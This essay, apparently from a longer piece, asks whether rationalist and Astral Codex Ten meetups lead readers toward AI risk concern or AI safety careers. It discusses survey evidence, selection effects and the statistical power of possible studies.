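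Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether people who attend Astral Codex Ten or LessWrong meetups are more likely to identify as effective altruists, though a LessWrong user once suggested checking this for LessWrong. In each Astral Codex Ten survey, about 7,000 people let Alexander publish their answers. In *ACX Survey Results 2022*, he invites anyone to download the data and "scoop" him, although he leaves out a few questions to protect people's privacy. His own highlights from 2025 did not cover meetups.

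So it is not known whether attendees are more worried about AI than other readers, or more likely to be effective altruists or to have changed career. As a baseline for readers as a whole, *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that in 2025, 43% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. The author warned that AI had written much of the code for the analysis. If attendees are like other respondents, a recruiter at a meetup would meet almost as many people with little or no worry about the risk as people who are worried about it.

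The LessWrong surveys don't show whether the blog or the meetups changed where people ended up either. In late 2023, 40% of respondents had been to a LessWrong meetup, 14% went regularly and 28% considered themselves effective altruists, but the published results don't show how these groups overlap. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) collects answers that its organizer uses to work out how to help meetups, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

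The blog's survey is large enough to detect small differences between meetup attendees and other readers. In the public 2025 data, roughly 1,360 of the 5,500 respondents, about a quarter, had been to a meetup. If about 10% of readers gave a certain answer, a gap of two percentage points between the groups would be statistically significant.

But even a large gap would not show that the meetups caused it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 readers are already drawn to AI safety. Twenty of those 100 and nine of the other 900 will end up working in the field whether or not they attend a meetup. If 50 of the first group and 200 of the second attend, the 250 attendees would include about 12 future AI safety workers (4.8%), and the 750 non-attendees about 17 (2.3%). Attendees would be about twice as likely to enter the field, even though the meetups had no effect.

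Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who gets a job at an AI safety organization in Berkeley may start going to the meetup there because their new colleagues do. An analyst could compare attendees with other readers of the same age and profession who had followed Alexander for equally long, but that would not remove differences in how much they already cared about AI.

Anyone could avoid part of this problem by counting the readers who say the blog contributed to a change of career but who have never been to a meetup. Meetups can't have affected them directly, so the count would give a rough minimum for what people attribute to reading alone. The rest of those who say the blog contributed would include everyone for whom a meetup might have mattered.

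### Studies that could settle it

The closest model for a better study comes from an effective altruism conference in Melbourne, EAGxAustralia 2023. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, who helped organize it, surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later. Both times, they also surveyed effective altruists who did not attend. Organizers usually just ask attendees what they gained. Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this was likely to exaggerate the benefits, because most people enjoy these conferences and already believe in them.

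Before the conference, attendees already had about 13 friends in the movement, compared with five for the others, and had been to nearly twice as many of its events in the previous six months. A survey taken only afterwards would have made it look as though the conference had produced those friendships. Neither group changed much on any of 20 measures. The one significant difference was in donations, which Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed to a few people who give once a year.

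The conference may still have been useful. With 78 people in total, the study had less than a one in four chance of detecting a modest effect, such as a fifth of attendees moving up one step on a scale of how recently they had volunteered or read a book on the subject. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 200 people in each group. The main benefit may also go to a handful of people who find a job or a collaborator, and a small survey can easily miss them.

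Skyler could run something similar for the blog's meetups. In *Post-ACX Everywhere Welcome!*, an email to the Boston group, Crossman (2024) mentioned newcomers leaving their addresses and linked to a feedback survey that also goes to meetups around the world. New attendees could say at their first meetup what job they have, how worried they are about AI and whether they already know people in the field, then answer again every year. Readers who had planned to come but had a scheduling conflict would be a good comparison group. When 75 LessWrong users explained why they didn't go to meetups, almost half gave reasons such as inconvenience or scheduling. Such people probably resemble attendees more than readers who never wanted to go do.

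Measuring an effect on careers would take a much larger study than measuring one on opinions. If 1% of the comparison group and 2% of attendees moved into AI safety, the study would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 42% of the Australian respondents dropped out within six months. At that rate, Skyler would have to start with about 4,000 new attendees, which is probably twice as many people as attend a whole round.

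Researchers could compare cities instead of following individuals. Alexander's dated lists, such as the 171 cities in *Meetups Everywhere 2024*, show where and when groups appeared. Researchers could find pairs of cities with similar numbers of readers, only one of which gained an organizer, and count how many people from each later applied to AI safety programmes. They would have to record where applicants lived when the group began, because successful applicants tend to move away.

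An organizer is more likely to come forward where people are already interested, so cities with meetups might have differed from those without them from the start. A fairer study would look at cities that lost an organizer for an unrelated reason, such as a spouse's new job. Few cities would qualify, and most would send nobody into AI safety in a given year with or without a meetup.

A randomized experiment would deal with selection best. Some effective altruists have discussed turning away a random set of qualified applicants from conferences, but the organizers thought the drawbacks were too great. Alexander could avoid turning anyone away by sending an extra reminder about the next meetup to a random half of his subscribers and later surveying both halves. This might work for opinions about AI, but not for careers. If the reminder raised attendance from 2% to 4%, and attending made a person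 five percentage points more likely to enter the field, the two halves would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting that difference would take over 300,000 people, more than twice his number of subscribers.

The cheapest option would be to survey applicants to programmes such as MATS. The form should include separate questions about when they first read the blog, when they first went to a meetup, and what they were planning to do at each point. If half of the applicants who read the blog had been to a meetup before they became interested in AI safety, compared with a quarter of readers in general, that would be a reason to pay for one of the larger studies. If the shares were about the same, the meetups would probably not be leading many readers into the field.
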